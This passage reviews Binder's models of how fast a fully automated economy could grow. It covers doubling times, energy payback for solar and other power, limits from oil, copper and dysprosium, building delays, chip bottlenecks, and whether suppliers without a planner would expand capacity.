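Binder's upper limit for i, the share of output invested, is 13%, which is the share of American output that now goes into equipment, buildings and housing. At that limit, if the growth rate g is 0.59 and v is 3, the first doubling takes 4.5 years. Investing only 1% of output lengthens this to 8.8 years, and 0.1% to 12.7 years. A small group of determined investors could therefore start the process, though the rest of the country would wait longer for the results. The growth rate matters more than the share invested, since halving g lengthens the 4.5 years to 7.

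The second doubling takes only another 1.8 years in this example. By then the automated sector is as large as the old economy, and most of its new capital comes from its own output.

A more detailed model with 71 industries shows the same pattern. Binder assumes a planner who directs investment to make the economy grow as fast as possible while maintaining today's level of consumption. The model uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as a rough measure of the economy's size.

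| Conditions, with plants at emergency use | First doubling of energy output | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| No building delays, no limit on investment | 2.4 years | 1.4 more years |
| Half-year delays, half of output invested | 4.3 years | 2.3 more years |
| One-year delays, 30% of output invested | 6.7 years | more than 3 more years |

Machinery and metal output double within months because those industries start small. Electricity takes longest to double because the industry is large and needs a lot of equipment per dollar of output. Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't help, since the industries that make equipment cannot use the money any faster. Tearing down offices and shops for their materials saves a few months at most.

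In the model, more than 20 million robots are at work after about four years. If their number is doubling yearly by then, robot makers are building roughly 10 million a year, which is within Denain and Rivière's plausible range for a surge in demand. But their estimate assumed a lot of new reducer capacity, so the match between the two figures does not show that suppliers would build it.

### Cheaper machines and older methods

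Those estimates keep the production methods of 2017, which suit an economy with expensive workers and low interest rates. Binder then asks how much faster growth could be if producers chose methods for an economy with neither. Firms would no longer need offices, canteens or driver's cabs, for example. Removing such costs, and cutting building times to the fastest already achieved, gives a growth rate of 0.88 at emergency use. Binder considers this change the most certain.

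Fast growth also favours equipment that is cheap and wears out quickly. Suppose a $100 machine loses 5% of its value a year, and a $60 machine that does the same work loses 20%. Each year the owner has to cover this wear and the return that the money could have earned elsewhere:

| Return available elsewhere | Yearly cost of the $100 machine | Yearly cost of the $60 machine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 | $15 |
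| 80% | $85 | $60 |

The durable machine is the better buy at an ordinary rate of return, but the flimsy one is better in an economy that doubles every year, because the $40 saved could be spent on building more machines. If that growth continued over a machine's 30-year life, the economy would grow more than a billion-fold, so the machine's last decades of service hardly matter.

Older production methods can raise the maximum growth rate for a similar reason. Since 1947 American industry has replaced workers with equipment. This raised output per worker, but it also raised the capital needed per dollar of output, and the maximum growth rate with free labour has fallen by more than half. If robots are cheap, a steel mill with many workers and little machinery becomes attractive again. Binder identified 97 goods similar enough to compare across the decades, such as aluminium and electricity,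 and used the model to find the cheapest method for each among those used in five different years between 1947 and 2017.

Together, these changes bring the maximum growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The upper half of this range is much less reliable than the 0.59 from the first part. Some of the limits on how flimsy equipment can get are guesses by the AI model Claude that aren't based on measurements. Estimates of how readily firms substitute between machines and workers come from small changes in wages, whereas here the cost of labour falls by over 90%. Methods from 1947 are also unlikely to help with reducers that have to be accurate to 0.005 mm.

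### Energy as the tightest limit

In the fourth part, Binder looks for the industry that limits growth most. He calculates a payback time for each industry, which is how long its equipment and buildings take to produce as much of the industry's own product as went into making them, directly or through suppliers. If a power station needs a year to generate the electricity that went into building it, the economy cannot grow faster than a rate of 1 a year, however efficient the rest of the economy is.

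| | With today's energy sources | With electricity from solar farms |
|---|---|---|
| Payback time of oil and gas extraction | 0.11 years | 0.01 years |
| Payback time of electric power | 0.08 years | 1.57 years |
| Payback time of machine tools | 0.08 years | 0.08 years |
| Payback time of iron and steel | 0.05 years | 0.05 years |
| Maximum growth rate of the whole economy | 1.15 | 0.48 |

With solar farms, electricity alone limits growth to 1/1.57, or 0.64 a year. This supports the commenter who told Davidson and Hadshar that solar panels take too long to generate as much energy as was used to make them. With today's energy sources, the growth rate is 1.15. If energy cost nothing, the rate would rise only to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

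Most of the material in a modern solar panel is there to make it last 25 years outdoors. Binder therefore sketches a solar power system that has to last only one year, with panels made of thin plastic film that robots would roll out and staple to the ground. Including batteries and 1,000 km of power lines, the system would take about 10 days to generate as much energy as was used to make its materials.

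The factories that make the film, aluminium and batteries take energy to build as well. In an economy growing at rate g, the average age of a machine is 1/g, so faster growth leaves less time to spread a factory's energy cost over its output. Binder writes the full payback time as a + bg. The first term, a, is 10.4 days for the system itself. The second adds up, for each process, the payback time of the energy it uses directly, multiplied by the time a plant must run before it has processed as much energy as it took to build. Aluminium smelting, for example, contributes about 3 days × 16 days, and all the processes together bring b to 154. Growth cannot exceed one divided by the payback time, so at the limit

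bg² + ag − 1 = 0.

The solution is a growth rate of about 5.4% a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Construction and processing delays raise the doubling time to 16 days. With transport delays added to every link, it ranges from ten days to a month across the various designs.

This result shows that energy need not limit growth to one doubling a year forever, but it is not a forecast for robots. The panels use a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and researchers have tested a key battery material for only hundreds of hours, not a year. Binder also acknowledges that robots and chips need much longer supply chains, which may limit growth more tightly and are harder to analyse using physics.

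### Oil, copper and magnets

All these figures assume that machines can do all the work of producing goods, including construction and mining. In the first two parts of the series, Binder also assumes that each industry keeps using the same inputs per unit of output as in 2017, however much it grows. This second assumption is pessimistic about technology but optimistic about mining, because miners take the best deposits first.

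Oil would run short first. People have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels and could recover another 1.5 trillion. Binder estimates that a third of the oil used so far went into building today's stock of factories, roads and machines. Doubling that stock would take 0.7–1 trillion barrels, and multiplying it by five would take 2.5–3.5 trillion, far more than remains. Natural gas could support a stock about eight to ten times today's, and coal a much larger one, but burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate. A reader pointed out that factories can turn gas and coal into liquid fuel. Binder agreed that there are many substitutes and that the limit applies only to present methods.

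An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives growth rates of 0.50 for nuclear power and 0.45 for solar power with four hours of batteries, compared with 0.79 for today's energy sources, all at emergency use and with the costs projected for 2030. Binder's main estimate of 0.59 seems too high because it allows for the switch to clean energy only by doubling the capital that mining, oil and gas need, which lowers growth to 0.70. Starting from the solar figure and adding the same delays would give about 0.4, or a doubling time of just under two years, before any consumption. Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for reliable power, so the rate with today's batteries would be even lower.

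Metals have a much smaller effect. Copper ore mined today is about 0.5% metal. In an economy five times as large, the grade would be about 0.25%, so producing each tonne of copper would mean digging and crushing twice as much rock, with twice the equipment. But copper mining is such a small part of the economy that even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times the capital, growth would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77.

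This reassurance holds only for ore with at least about 0.1% copper. Below that, the copper is locked inside the crystals of ordinary minerals instead of forming separate grains, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse's fallback, ordinary rock with 0.006% copper, is far below this threshold, so it would take much more energy than the amount of rock suggests. Aluminium is a more realistic alternative. It already carries most overhead power, and a motor wound with it is about 1.3 times as large as one wound with copper.

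Dysprosium may be a more serious problem for robots. This rare metal keeps the strongest permanent magnets working at high temperatures, and most of it comes from southern China and Myanmar. It occurs mixed with other rare earths, so to get it, miners would have to process 50 to 100 times as much material that few people want. In an economy five times as large, mining it would need about four times as much capital per tonne. Ordinary ferrite magnets contain no dysprosium, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so robot joints that used them would be heavy.

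### How much building delays matter

A factory under construction uses up steel and machines without producing anything. The faster the economy grows, the more output those materials could have generated elsewhere. Binder counts the average wait as about half the construction time, since builders install some of the materials near the end. With plants at emergency use, the maximum growth rates are:

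| Average wait for new buildings | No wait for equipment | Six-month wait for equipment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Six months | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| One year | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Two years | 0.49 | 0.46 |

Most factories take one to two years to build. Wartime aircraft plants took 31 months to reach full production, which corresponds to an average wait of about 1.3 years. Including that wait and another six months for equipment lengthens the doubling time to about 1.4 years, but growth would still be fast, at roughly 0.5 a year.

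They matter more for the faster rates in the third part. In an economy with one industry, where capital makes a times its own value in a year and each new machine starts work after T years, the growth rate satisfies

g = a × e^(−gT).

With a two-year wait, an a of 0.79 gives growth of 0.37. Doubling a raises growth only to 0.54, because a larger share of the capital is not yet in use. With a six-month wait, doubling a would raise growth from 0.59 to 0.97. Better recipes therefore raise growth much less if construction stays slow.

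### Chips and industry averages

A reader of the series expected advanced chips to be the main bottleneck, because chip plants are extremely complex and slow to build, and doubling their output every year with current technology might be very difficult. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are a small share of the capital the economy needs, and that the industry could make up for long lead times by starting more plants. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that a chip shortage might be hidden inside a larger industry in the tables.

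The reader was not convinced, because the disagreement is about whether more money can quickly expand such a complex industry. If it can't, chips could limit growth even if they are a small share of cost, as with the "vitamin parts" of NASA's lunar factory. Another reader suggested that the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, would be hard to make in large numbers, but that older kinds of chip would be much easier to scale up. Binder's answer would be stronger if robots could run on older chips or if AI needed less computing.

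Binder had no data on factories that mass-produce humanoids, so the robot industry's recipe is 40% average machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. Those averages combine precision reducers with much simpler gearboxes. The table has 398 industries, but official figures on equipment and buildings cover only about 70 broad groups, and each industry takes its capital intensity from its group. Even if making reducers needed twice as much equipment as making average machinery, the table would not show it.

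Binder has some evidence that averaging makes the estimates too low. For the United States, the 45-industry table gives 0.54 and the 398-industry table 0.61, so more detail raised the result. He also notes that in a typical manufacturing industry, a plant in the top tenth makes about 50% more than the average from the same inputs, and he thinks AI could close roughly a third of that gap. But neither point is evidence about a part that the tables do not list separately. In the two-industry example, parts making was more than a third of all output, and the doubled capital needs cut growth from 79% to 47%. Reducers would be a far smaller share of a whole economy, so an error about them would barely change Binder's overall rate, though it could make a forecast of the number of robots badly wrong.

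### A planner in place of suppliers

Vasco Grilo, who reposted Forethought's podcast interview with Binder in September 2026, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because Binder calculates a maximum growth rate. Binder writes that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right.

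Binder's August 2026 article argues that an explosion would be hard to stop. Binder thinks slow adoption would delay it by a few years at most, and regulation could stop it only by holding in every country at once. A two-year lead would give a country that allowed the robots four times the output of its neighbours. He also does not see the few tasks that might still need people, discussed with Hanson's model, as much of an obstacle. These arguments make a permanent worldwide ban look unlikely, but they are less convincing about timing, because a government or a supplier can hesitate for years without anyone deciding to stop.

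The calculation assumes no such hesitation. In the first part, capacity expands wherever the growing economy needs it, and in the second, an all-knowing planner decides where it expands. Rosenstein-Rodan wanted a single huge trust to do this planner's job. Real parts suppliers decide for themselves, without knowing what their customers will do. If the economy doubles every year and a reducer plant takes two years to build, the supplier has to start building capacity for four times today's orders.

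In principle, prices could guide investment between the two industries without a planner. At the prices in the two-industry example, a dollar's worth of robots earns $0.70 a year in parts making and $0.90 in robot making, after paying for parts and wear. Investors would therefore prefer to make robots, and parts would run short. If parts then became 11% more expensive relative to robots, both industries would earn 79% a year, equal to the maximum growth rate, and parts makers would have as much reason to expand as robot makers.

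Prices that balance returns in this way always exist in the model, but a supplier also has to believe that they will last and that its plant will be busy. If the parts maker ran at 43% of capacity, as Leaderdrive did in 2024, its return would drop from 79% to 28%. Reducer makers' real margins are much thinner than these figures. If caution kept parts makers' growth to 25% a year, robot output could not grow faster than that for long, because robot makers in the model cannot use fewer parts per robot. The fleet would then double every 2.8 years instead of every 0.9 years, even with no change in the robots or factories.
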